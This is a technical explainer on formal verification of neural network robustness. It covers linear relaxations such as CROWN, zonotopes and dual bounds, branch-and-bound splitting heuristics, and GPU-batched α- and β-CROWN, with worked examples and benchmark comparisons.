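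According to Zhang and colleagues, CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations for a network with m layers of n neurons each. A backward pass for all n neurons of a layer takes about n³ operations for every layer it crosses, and passes from deeper layers cross more layers. Interval bounds take only about mn² operations, so CROWN takes roughly mn times as many, where mn is the number of neurons in the network. But solving a linear program for every neuron took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN in their tests on small networks. For a network with more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to find a radius within which it could rule out a given rival class. That time includes a binary search, which repeats the whole computation at different radii.

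Loose intermediate-layer bounds make the triangles and lines of later layers looser. Suppose that y in the two-neuron network is the pre-activation of a neuron in a second hidden layer instead of the output. Its true range is 0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron is stable. Interval arithmetic gives −1.5 to 2.5, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable. CROWN raises the lower bound to −0.5, but its upper bound is worse. The pass for the maximum uses the lower lines of the two first-layer neurons, and CROWN sets the slopes of these lines to 1 because u = |l| for both neurons. This gives y ≤ 2.5 − 2·x1, which reaches 4.5 at x1 = −1.

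CROWN is therefore not always tighter than interval arithmetic. A verifier can run both and keep the better bound on each side, which here gives bounds of −0.5 and 2.5. The neuron still looks unstable, but its triangle is smaller. When the pre-activation is 0.5, the correct output is also 0.5, but the triangle allows outputs up to 1.25 with the interval bounds and 0.83 with the combined bounds. Salman and colleagues list this accumulation of errors among the likely reasons for weak bounds, particularly in very deep networks.

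### Wong and Kolter's dual bound and DeepPoly

Wong and Kolter had arrived at nearly the same computation a year earlier, starting from the linear program. Every linear program that minimises a function has a dual, a second program that maximises a different function over different variables. Any permitted choice of the dual variables gives a value no higher than the minimum of the original program. A verifier can therefore get a sound lower bound without searching for the best choice.

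Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass, almost identical to the one that computes gradients during training, computes permitted values for the triangle program's dual variables. The pass starts from the margin's coefficients and multiplies them by each layer's weights in turn. At an unstable neuron, it also multiplies by u/(u − l) or by a freely chosen α between 0 and 1, depending on the coefficient's sign. These factors are the slopes of CROWN's upper and lower lines. Wong and Kolter also set α to u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. Salman and colleagues showed that Wong and Kolter's algorithm becomes CROWN if α follows CROWN's rule instead.

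The duality also shows that, with the intermediate-layer bounds held fixed, the best combination of slopes gives exactly the value of the linear program. α-CROWN later used gradient ascent to search for that combination. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN's simpler rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines, on a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons. CROWN increased the average radius they could prove safe by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, but also increased the average time from 9 to 17 seconds.

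Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019, building on abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs. Like CROWN, DeepPoly bounds each neuron with one upper and one lower line, whose slopes may differ. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, added bounds of this kind that year.

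### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors, called generators, to a centre, with each generator multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. The input box is a zonotope with one generator per input. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, which the verifier computes by multiplying the centre and generators by the weights. Neurons that depend on the same input share its coefficient, which preserves the relationship between them that intervals lose.

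An unstable ReLU does introduce an error. The verifier encloses its graph between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l) and adds a new coefficient e for the position between them:

h = λz + δ + δe, with δ = −λl/2 and −1 ≤ e ≤ 1.

In the two-neuron network, λ and δ are both ½, so the margin becomes 1.5 − x1 − e1/2 − e2/2, which lies between −0.5 and 3.5. A single forward pass bounds every neuron, but each unstable neuron adds a generator that the verifier must carry through all later layers.

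Several tools in the 2025 competition work with zonotopes. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, sends batches of them through the network on a graphics processor. A year earlier, it had mainly used polynomial zonotopes, which can also be non-convex and so can follow a network's true set of outputs more closely. PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, combines several kinds of zonotope. Two other tools, nnenum and Vanderbilt University's NNV, use zonotopes alongside other methods.

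### How tight the bounds are

The table shows the bounds that each method gives for the two-neuron network before any split.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Upper bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Zonotopes | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| CROWN | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Linear program with triangles | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| True range | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The property holds, but none of the four methods proves it, because their lower bounds on the margin are all negative. In this example, the linear program's bound is no better than CROWN's.

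On trained networks it is better, but often not by enough. Salman and colleagues compared Wong and Kolter's bound with the tightest version of the linear program, which also solves linear programs for the intermediate-layer bounds. They also included results from the MILP verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, with a time limit of one hour. The table gives the verified accuracy for three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column shows the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the MILP verifier found no counterexample, so the true robust accuracy cannot be higher.

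| Training | Radius | Wong and Kolter's bound | Linear programs | MILP | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| Against PGD attacks | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

For the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the faster method proves robustness for nearly all the images on which the network is robust. For the other two networks, the linear programs raise the share of images proved robust by about ten percentage points, but they take far more computation and still fail on more than half of the images that are provably robust or undecided. Methods that relax each ReLU separately in this way cannot do better than the linear programs, although *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter single-neuron relaxation that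 can. The MILP verifier starts from the same triangles but can also split the problem, and it proves robustness for a further 17% of the images on the ordinary network and 27% on the one trained against attacks.

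## Splitting the problem and choosing where to split

Bounds that relax each ReLU separately fail to prove robustness for many robust images, so a verifier has to split the problem. It can cut the input box in two, or it can pick an unstable neuron and treat its positive and negative inputs as separate cases. Either method replaces one subproblem with two, so an unhelpful split near the start of the search roughly doubles the work that follows.

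### Cutting the box or fixing a neuron

An input split cuts the input box in half along one dimension. Bunel and colleagues name two advantages over a neuron split, which fixes a neuron's sign. Both halves of the box always contain inputs, whereas a neuron split can leave a subproblem that no input satisfies. Narrowing the input range also tightens the pre-activation bounds in every layer, while a neuron split may not tighten the bounds in layers before that neuron.

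These advantages fade as the number of inputs grows. Halving every side of a box once produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes for n inputs, which is 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and a 237-digit number of boxes for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A verifier doesn't have to cut every side, but each cut achieves less when there are more inputs. In interval arithmetic, if all the weights have the same size, halving the range of one input narrows a first-layer pre-activation's interval by 10% with five inputs, but by only 0.06% with 784.

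A search that splits on neurons reaches an exact answer once it has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron. Splitting the input only brings the bounds closer to the true margin as the boxes shrink. The verifier eventually proves any property with a positive minimum margin this way, but the number of splits has no limit known in advance.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Bunel and colleagues found little difference between cutting the longest side of the box and splitting on neurons in a fixed order. On MNIST networks, BaBSB, which cuts the box, settled some of the easier properties within 100 seconds but did much worse than a MILP solver, while BaBSR, which splits on neurons, did better than the solver. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of split, because BaBSB also spends time solving linear programs for the intermediate-layer bounds. A third method combined those linear programs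 with neuron splits and settled none of the properties.

Current verifiers use both kinds of split. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits the input box for small networks and splits on neurons in larger ReLU networks, while CORA does both at once. A large network can still have few inputs. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary.

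### The two-neuron network as a tree

The earlier proof for the two-neuron network, whose margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), forms this tree, with each subproblem's lower bound on the right:

```
whole box                    −0.5   split
├─ x1 + x2 ≤ 0                0.5   discard
└─ x1 + x2 ≥ 0               −0.5   split
   ├─ x1 − x2 ≤ 0             0.5   discard
   └─ x1 − x2 ≥ 0             0.5   discard
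```

CROWN's backward pass gives the same five bounds as the linear programs. The second split is necessary because x1 − x2 still ranges from −2 to 2 where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so the first split leaves the second neuron's triangle as large as before.

Cutting the range of x1 in half, and then cutting its upper half again, also takes five bounds:

```
x1 from −1 to 1              −0.5   split
├─ x1 from −1 to 0            1.17  discard
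└─ x1 from 0 to 1            −0.17  split
   ├─ x1 from 0 to 0.5        0.7   discard
   └─ x1 from 0.5 to 1        0.1   discard
```

Here each cut narrows the ranges of both pre-activations, which shrinks both triangles. Cutting x2 first is worse because both halves then have a bound of −0.17, so the verifier has to split each half again and compute at least seven bounds in total.

BaBSB is designed to avoid such mistakes. For every input, it computes quick bounds for both halves with Wong and Kolter's method, then cuts the input whose weaker half has the highest bound. In this example the rule produces a tie because the weaker half has a bound of −0.17 either way, although only cutting x1 leaves a half that the verifier can discard. Bunel and colleagues mention other criteria, such as comparing the stronger halves, which would favour x1 here. BaBSB computes two bounds per input, or 10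 for an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 for an MNIST image.

A verifier can sometimes shrink the box without splitting it. CROWN's first bound in the example is 0.5 − x1, which is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5. Recomputing the bound on only that part of the box gives 0.1, which proves the property without a split. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses linear constraints to clip the domain in a similar way, and it works with both input splits and neuron splits. On some instances it removed 96% of the subproblems.

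### Estimating the effect of a neuron split

In integer programming, strong branching chooses a split by trying every possible one, bounding both resulting subproblems and keeping the best split. With 312 unstable neurons, that would mean computing 624 bounds before each split. Verifiers instead use a branching heuristic, which *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes as a scoring function that estimates the bound after each possible split. The heuristic has to be fast, because time spent choosing splits leaves less time for computing bounds.

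BaBSR scores all unstable neurons in a single backward pass. For a neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u and bias b, let λ = u/(u − l) be the slope of the triangle's top side. Let c be the amount by which the margin falls when the neuron's output rises by one, according to the backward pass. The score is

s = | min(λcb, (λ − 1)cb) + λ|l| · max(c, 0) |.

The first entry in the minimum is for the subproblem where the neuron is inactive, and the second is for the one where it is active. The factor λ|l| is the triangle's greatest height above the ReLU, which occurs at z = 0. A neuron therefore scores highly if its triangle is tall and its output has a strong effect on the margin.

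In the two-neuron network, both neurons have λ = ½, c = 1, b = 0 and l = −2, so each scores 1. BaBSR therefore predicts that a split will raise the bound by 1, which is correct for the subproblem x1 + x2 ≤ 0 but wrong for x1 + x2 ≥ 0. In the second subproblem, the constant in CROWN's linear bound rises by 1, but the coefficient of x1 + x2 also changes from −½ to −1, which cancels the gain. BaBSR ignores such changes earlier in the network because tracking them could take two more backward passes for every neuron.

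Bunel and colleagues added two rules based on experience. Splitting in the sparsest convolutional layer, where each neuron depends on few others, often barely improved the overall bound, so BaBSR avoids that layer until the scores elsewhere are small. When all scores are close to zero, they consider the scores uninformative and suggest choosing at random, preferably from the other layers.

### Shortlists and learned choices

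Filtered smart branching uses the quickly computed scores only to shortlist neurons. De Palma and colleagues introduced it in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. They changed how BaBSR's score combines its two estimates, aiming to favour neurons whose split improves both subproblems. In each layer, the heuristic shortlists the neuron with the highest modified score and the one with the largest product of the triangle's height and c. It then bounds both subproblems for each candidate, using the better of CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, and picks the neuron for which the lower of the two bounds is highest. A network with six hidden layers has at most 12 candidates, so this takes at most 24 subproblem bounds instead of hundreds.

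Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. It takes the neurons and connections of the network being verified as input. Strong branching, which is slow, is then needed only during training. They report that their method needed about half as many branches and half as much verification time as the best hand-designed heuristic at the time. A model trained on small networks performed similarly on larger ones, which matters because strong branching is slowest there.

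De Palma and colleagues compared these heuristics on three convolutional networks, using the same bounding method and graphics processor. The table gives the average number of subproblems and average time per property.

| Heuristic | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's score | 146,700 in 823 s | 67,496 in 524 s | 15,443 in 234 s |
| Modified score alone | 125,989 in 704 s | 38,477 in 300 s | 13,573 in 256 s |
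| Lu and Kumar's learned heuristic | 92,904 in 634 s | 25,337 in 275 s | 3,959 in 88 s |
| Filtered smart branching | 85,434 in 546 s | 20,324 in 247 s | 1,702 in 32 s |

Compared with BaBSR's score, filtered smart branching reduced the number of subproblems by 42%, 70% and 89% on the three networks, and the time by 34%, 53% and 86%. Choosing the splits took negligible time compared with computing the bounds. The learned heuristic performed nearly as well on two of the networks but needed training first. De Palma and colleagues left out its fine-tuning during verification and expected the omission to make little difference.

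Rules that imitate strong branching are limited because strong branching looks only one split ahead. In the two-neuron tree, the first split leaves the weaker subproblem at −0.5, so scoring the split by its weaker subproblem shows no progress. But the shortest proof by neuron splits starts with that split. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes simulating several splits before choosing one.

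Reinforcement learning can also take later splits into account, because it trains a program on the eventual outcome of a series of choices. *Learning to Split* (2025) applies it to neuron splits. The code, which mayaswissa published as *LearningToSplit*, builds on the verifier Marabou and trains the splitting rule with two variants of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each possible choice. One variant also learns from demonstrations. The benchmarks include four properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which are far smaller than most image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues also list a paper on verification with reinforcement learning by the developers of NeuralSAT, another verifier, that was accepted for the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

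Other heuristics start from the input at which the relaxation reaches its minimum. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that existing scores ignore this input and measure uncertainty over the whole subproblem. Its score measures the gap between each neuron's relaxed and true output at that input. In the two-neuron network, the relaxation reaches its minimum of −0.5 at points including (1, 1), where only the second neuron's relaxed output is wrong. Splitting on the second neuron removes this false counterexample, but splitting on the first does not. The overall bound stays at −0.5 in both cases, because splitting on the second neuron leaves a similar false counterexample at (1, −1).

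### When a better choice does not help

Reducing the number of subproblems does not always make a proof faster. On the Deep network, the modified score alone reduced the number of subproblems by 12% but increased the average time by 9%. De Palma and colleagues explain that it tended to split on neurons in earlier layers, so their program had to recompute bounds for more of the layers that followed. On the Wide network, the modified score, the learned heuristic and filtered smart branching all left 6% of the properties unfinished, although their average number of subproblems ranged from about 20,000 to 38,000.

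The estimates can also become less reliable as the search proceeds. On an MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSR was much faster than a MILP solver on easy properties, but the solver was slightly better on the hardest ones. They suspect that BaBSR's rough scores no longer reflect the remaining possible improvements after many splits. On a larger network, where slow linear programs kept the number of splits at least ten times lower, BaBSR outperformed the solver throughout. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the networks also differed in size.

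BaBSR's score also fails when neurons are correlated, because it treats all other neurons as unchanged. If two neurons compute nearly the same weighted sum, fixing the sign of one largely determines the sign of the other. Bunel and colleagues tested the effect on small networks with highly correlated neurons in each layer. The MILP solver did best, and the methods that cut the input box did worst. Among the methods that split on neurons, the two weakest were BaBSR and one that recomputed every intermediate-layer bound with linear programs, which took too long. A compromise that used linear programs for just one layer did better than either.

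### Which subproblem comes next

A verifier also has to decide which open subproblem to take up next. If the property holds, this order usually doesn't affect the total number of subproblems, because the verifier must eventually split every subproblem with a negative bound, and the threshold for discarding one is always zero. In general optimisation, finding a good solution early tightens the threshold, so the order affects how many subproblems the solver can discard. Programs such as Reluplex and Planet are a partial exception, because a conflict found in one branch can rule out parts of another.

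If the property is false, a good order can end the search early, since a single counterexample is enough. Bunel and colleagues take the subproblem with the lowest bound first. Depending on the method, they then either try random inputs within it or run the network on the input that minimises the relaxation. That input can be a counterexample even when PGD gets stuck, as in the version of the two-neuron network with 1.9 in place of 2.5. The relaxation reaches its minimum exactly on the edge x1 = 1, so running the network there gives a margin of −0.1 and disproves the property before any split.

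A low bound can come from a loose relaxation rather than a nearby counterexample, so always following the lowest bound may mislead the search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) focuses on the order of subproblems, whereas earlier work had concentrated on choosing which neurons to split. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, draws on Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising branches and rarely visited ones. Fukuda and colleagues had already applied this technique to branch and bound in 2025.

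In practice, attacks find most counterexamples before the search begins. Ladner and colleagues report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that runs PGD and then computes bounds without splitting. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 and 1,982, so SuperSimple found about 15% fewer counterexamples and 73% fewer proofs. Splitting explains only part of this difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks.

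## Moving branch and bound to the GPU

In 2020, most complete verifiers still solved a linear program for every subproblem. Linear programming solvers run on ordinary processors and gain little from a graphics processor (GPU), which is fastest when it applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. CROWN's backward pass suits a GPU because it consists mainly of matrix multiplications. But CROWN's bounds are often looser than the linear program's, and CROWN cannot make full use of a split. α-CROWN tightens the bounds by tuning the slopes of CROWN's lines, and β-CROWN also accounts for the split constraints. With these additions, a verifier could use CROWN instead of linear programs and bound thousands of subproblems at the same time.

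### Tuning the slopes

CROWN uses a fixed rule to choose the slope α of the line below each unstable ReLU, although any value between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead used gradient ascent to search for slopes that give a higher bound. This method later became known as α-CROWN.

A network with a single neuron shows how much the slope can matter. Its margin is

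y = 0.25 + 2·ReLU(x) − x, with x between −1 and 1.

This is the same as 0.25 + |x|, so the true minimum is 0.25. The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the verifier replaces it with the lower line αx:

y ≥ 0.25 + (2α − 1)x.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.25 − |2α − 1| over the interval. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give −0.75, which proves nothing. A slope of 0.5 cancels x and gives 0.25, the exact minimum, without a split.

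Gradient ascent changes the slope in small steps in the direction that raises the bound. Suppose it starts at α = 1 with a step size of 0.1. The bound has a gradient of −2 there, so α moves to 0.8 and then to 0.6, and the bound rises from −0.75 to −0.35 and then to 0.05. The verifier can stop here because the bound is positive. It doesn't have to find the best slope, since every slope it tries gives a sound bound.

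In a larger network, the software that computes gradients for training can also compute the gradient of the bound with respect to all the slopes. After each gradient step, the verifier resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. Xu and colleagues estimate that optimizing the slopes this way takes one or two orders of magnitude less time than solving a linear program.

### Tighter bounds than the linear program

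When the intermediate-layer bounds l and u are fixed, the best slopes can only match the linear program's bound. But α-CROWN also computes l and u with backward passes, and tuning the slopes in those passes can raise the final bound above the linear program's.

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections illustrates this if its output becomes the pre-activation of a further neuron:

v = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with the margin 2.6 − ReLU(v).

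The true maximum of v is 2.5, so the smallest margin is 0.1. With its fixed slopes, CROWN bounds v between −0.5 and 4.5. A linear program that uses these bounds allows ReLU(v) to rise to 2.7 where v = 2.5, so its bound on the margin is −0.1. If the verifier lowers the slopes of the first two neurons to 0, the upper bound on v falls to 2.5. This shrinks the triangle for the last neuron and raises the bound on the margin to 0.1. Interval arithmetic would also find the upper bound of 2.5 in this small network, but its bounds get much looser in deeper networks.

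A linear programming solver cannot make this improvement itself, because l and u are fixed numbers in its constraints and turning them into variables would make the constraints nonlinear.

Wang and colleagues compared tuned slopes with a linear program that used CROWN's untuned intermediate-layer bounds, testing seven networks on 200 test images each. On an MNIST network, the tuned slopes gave a verified accuracy of 14.0% in an average of 2.7 seconds per image, while the linear program gave 3.5% in 22 seconds. On the six CIFAR-10 networks, the tuned slopes did no better than the linear program in four cases and gained at most one percentage point in the other two. However, they took 1.6 to 5.5 seconds per image, while the linear program took 119 to 1,570.

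Joint optimisation, Wang and colleagues' term for tuning all layers' bounds together, can involve a very large number of slopes. The best slope for one bound may be wrong for another, so ideally each neuron's lower and upper bounds would each have their own set of slopes for all earlier layers. With five hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons, the intermediate-layer bounds alone would need 200,000 slopes. Wang and colleagues reduce this to 2,000 by letting the neurons in each layer share their slopes. Xu and colleagues had used a single set of slopes for all bounds, or 500 in this example.

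### Adding the split constraints

Splitting on a neuron makes its ReLU linear and restricts the subproblem to inputs for which the pre-activation has the chosen sign. CROWN and α-CROWN use only the linearity, because their last step minimises a linear function over the whole input box.

In the one-neuron example, the margin is 0.25 + x in the subproblem with x ≥ 0 and 0.25 − x in the subproblem with x ≤ 0, so its minimum is 0.25 in both. But over the whole interval from −1 to 1, each function falls to −0.75, at an input that belongs to the other subproblem. If the verifier started with a slope of 0 or 1, the split has not improved the bound, and there are no slopes left to tune.

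The verifier could shorten the interval if there were only one input, but with several inputs, a constraint such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 cuts the box diagonally, leaving a region that is not a box. In the search tree for the two-neuron network, ignoring the constraints did not loosen CROWN's bounds, because in every subproblem an input that satisfied them also attained the minimum.

β-CROWN brings the constraint back with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that acts as a penalty for violating it. Let m(x) be the margin, and take the subproblem with z ≥ 0. Every input in this subproblem has βz ≥ 0, so subtracting βz from the margin cannot raise it. Minimising over the whole box instead of only the permitted part cannot raise the result either. Therefore

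min { m(x) : x in the box, z ≥ 0 } ≥ min { m(x) − βz : x in the box }.

For the subproblem with z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead. Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, and β = 0 gives the same bound as CROWN. The extra term is positive at inputs where z has the wrong sign for the subproblem, so a larger β makes those inputs less likely to determine the minimum.

In the one-neuron example, the bounds become

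- for x ≥ 0: 0.25 + x − βx = 0.25 + (1 − β)x
- for x ≤ 0: 0.25 − x + βx = 0.25 − (1 − β)x

With β = 1, x disappears from both, and both subproblems have a bound of 0.25.

In a deep network, the verifier adds these terms during the backward pass. Whenever the pass reaches the pre-activations of a layer, the verifier subtracts β from the coefficient of each neuron that it has fixed as active and adds β for each neuron fixed as inactive. Every split neuron has its own β. The pass then continues as before and ends with a linear function of the input:

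margin ≥ (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c.

Here β is the list of all multipliers, and a, P, q and c depend on the weights, the slopes and the intermediate-layer bounds. Over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, the minimum is

(a + Pβ)·x₀ − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ + q·β + c,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. With the slopes and intermediate-layer bounds fixed, this is a concave function of β, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that falls short of the best value. A pass costs about as much as one of CROWN's.

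Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN can match the linear program it replaces, which has triangles for the unsplit neurons and sign constraints for the split ones. If l and u are fixed, the best choice of all α and β gives exactly the program's minimum. Their proof shows that α and β correspond to variables of the program's dual. A few steps of gradient ascent may not reach the best α and β. If the verifier also tunes l and u, β-CROWN's bound can exceed that of the linear program with the original l and u.

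### Splits that contradict each other

Ignoring the constraints can also make a verifier incomplete. Xu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two identical neurons, for x between −1 and 1. The output is always 0, and the task is to prove that it is never negative. Fixing the first neuron as inactive and the second as active leaves the function −x. Only x = 0 fits both choices, but α-CROWN ignores this restriction and computes a lower bound of −1, the value of −x at x = 1. The verifier cannot discard the subproblem because this bound is negative, and it cannot split the subproblem further because both neurons are already fixed.

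Xu and colleagues therefore kept a linear programming solver in reserve, which their program calls when the number of open subproblems reaches 12,000. If the solver proves a subproblem or finds that no input satisfies its constraints, the program also checks the parent subproblem, because success there removes every subproblem below it.

β-CROWN makes the solver unnecessary. In this example, a multiplier of 1 for the first neuron adds x to −x and raises the bound to 0, which proves the property. When no input fits the splits at all, the bound can rise without limit. Suppose one split requires x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and another requires x + 0.5 ≤ 0. Giving both the same multiplier adds β(x + 0.5) − β(x − 0.5) = β to the function, so a large enough β lifts the bound above zero, and the verifier discards the subproblem.

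Gradient ascent may stop before it reaches that point. The verifier then wastes time on an empty subproblem, but its answers stay sound. Once all unstable neurons have a fixed sign, Wang and colleagues search for β more carefully, which guarantees completeness. They add that in most real cases the verifier finishes or runs out of time long before then.

### Bounding many subproblems at once

All subproblems of a property share the same network, so their backward passes use the same weight matrices and differ only in the slopes, multipliers and neuron bounds. A GPU can carry out these passes together. Verifiers such as BaBSR, which solve linear programs, take up one subproblem at a time. Xu and colleagues changed the loop to work on batches, and with β-CROWN it looks like this:

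```
tune the slopes and bound the whole problem
open ← [whole problem], unless its bound is positive
while open is not empty:
    take up to n subproblems from open
    choose a neuron in each and split on it
    repeat up to 20 times, for all new subproblems together:
        compute the bounds
        adjust α and β to raise them
    if an input found on the way has margin ≤ 0: return "violated"
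    discard the subproblems with a positive bound
    put the others into open
return "holds"
```

On a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, Wang and colleagues used n = 1,024 for three small CIFAR-10 networks, so each round produced up to 2,048 new subproblems. For a larger convolutional network and a residual network, also trained on CIFAR-10, they used only n = 10 and n = 8, respectively. They used n = 1,024 for a very similar convolutional network trained on MNIST, so network size isn't the only factor.

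Even with a GPU, recomputing all intermediate-layer bounds in each round took too much computation. Wang and colleagues compute them once, before the first split, and afterwards update only the bounds of the neurons they split on. These bounds are looser, but the verifier can process many more subproblems, and this worked better for most of their networks. The advantage of joint optimisation over the linear program therefore comes mainly from the start of the search.

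Xu and colleagues also take at most 100 gradient steps on the whole problem and 10 on each later batch, and they stop sooner if the bounds turn positive or no longer improve.

The list of open subproblems also takes up memory. Xu and colleagues set their limit of 12,000 because of their GPU's memory. The program by Wang and colleagues stops without an answer when the list reaches a set length, so although the method is complete in theory, a hard property can exhaust the memory before the time runs out.

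### Dual solvers for the same linear program

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, had already moved the bounding to a GPU in a different way. They make two copies of each layer's pre-activations, with A as the output of the previous layer and B as the input to the ReLUs. The linear program requires A = B. The method drops this requirement and adds ρ·(B − A) to the function it minimises, where ρ contains one multiplier for each neuron. With ρ fixed, the problem splits into separate problems for each layer, which simple formulas solve.

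Any ρ gives a valid lower bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. To improve the bound, it moves ρ in the direction of B − A, the disagreement between the copies. In the one-neuron example, the bound is

0.25 + min(−(1 + ρ)A) + min(2·ReLU(B) + ρB),

with A and B each between −1 and 1. At ρ = 0 it is −0.75, from A = 1, while the second minimum allows any B from −1 to 0. The disagreement B − A is negative, so ρ falls, and at ρ = −1 the bound reaches 0.25.

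At the best ρ, the method gives the same bound as the linear program with triangles. It can also use the split constraints, since each layer's problem keeps the limits l ≤ B ≤ u and a split sets one of them to 0. With this method, Bunel and colleagues could solve several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU. According to Wang and colleagues, however, the method typically needs hundreds of steps to come close to the linear program's value and cannot easily tune the intermediate-layer bounds at the same time.

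Xu and colleagues compared it with α-CROWN on the same hardware, using BaBSR's splitting rule for both. They tested three CIFAR-10 classifiers, Base, Wide and Deep, which have 3,172, 6,244 and 3,756 ReLUs. On the hardest properties of the Base network, the two methods took almost the same average time (628 and 634 seconds). α-CROWN was faster on the Wide network (375 seconds against 511) and on the Deep network (82 against 230).

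In 2021, De Palma and colleagues presented the verifier BaDNB in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. BaDNB combines the decomposition with filtered smart branching. Another of their methods from that year uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle. This relaxation can have exponentially many constraints, each with its own dual variable, so the solver works with a small "active set" of these variables and extends it as needed. Wang and colleagues point out that the method requires special code for convolutions, which makes it hard to implement efficiently.

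### Speed on the standard benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 properties for each of the Base, Wide and Deep networks, with a time limit of one hour. For each property, the verifier must determine whether small changes to one image can make the network prefer a given rival class. The table shows each verifier's average time and the share of properties on which it timed out.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
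|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with linear programs | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| Lagrangian decomposition, BaBSR's splits | 808 s, 20% | 506 s, 10% | 266 s, 4% |
| α-CROWN, BaBSR's splits | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| Active set, BaBSR's splits | 382 s, 7% | 166 s, 3% | 190 s, 2% |
| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's splits | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
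| β-CROWN, filtered smart branching | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN was about 10, 24 and 450 times as fast as BaBSR with linear programs. BaBSR timed out on more than a third of the properties, so the true ratios are probably higher. But Wang and colleagues took the other verifiers' results from earlier publications, so differences in hardware affect the comparison, and small gaps between the GPU methods are weak evidence that one is faster than another.

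On the Base network, BaBSR bounded an average of 1,021 subproblems per property, or one every 2.3 seconds. β-CROWN with filtered smart branching bounded about 208,000, or roughly 1,760 per second. The active-set method, which uses a tighter relaxation, bounded only about 12,000. When both used the same splitting rule, β-CROWN bounded 42 times as many subproblems as the active-set method but took less time.

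### How much came from the hardware

Xu and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately. The table shows how many times faster than BaBSR each version was. The first column covers the easiest properties of the Base network, and the second covers the hardest.

| Version | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches, untuned slopes | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
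| Tuned slopes, one split at a time | 5.6 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Tuned slopes and batches | 44 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 35 |

When the slopes were untuned, processing batches of subproblems on a GPU was slightly slower than solving linear programs, because the bounds were too loose to make progress. Once the bounds were tight enough, batching made the verifier two to eight times faster.

All three versions ran on a GPU. Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN, with filtered smart branching, on ordinary processor cores.

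| Hardware | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 processor core | 249 s | 178 s | 47 s |
| 16 processor cores | 223 s | 172 s | 44 s |
| 1 GPU | 118 s | 78 s | 5.7 s |

On a single core, β-CROWN was 9 to 58 times as fast as the published results for BaBSR with linear programs. Part of this gain comes from the better splitting rule, although on the GPU that rule at most halved the average time. Switching to the GPU reduced the average time by another factor of two to eight, so most of the improvement on these small networks came from the algorithm. Wang and colleagues expect the GPU to matter more on larger networks.

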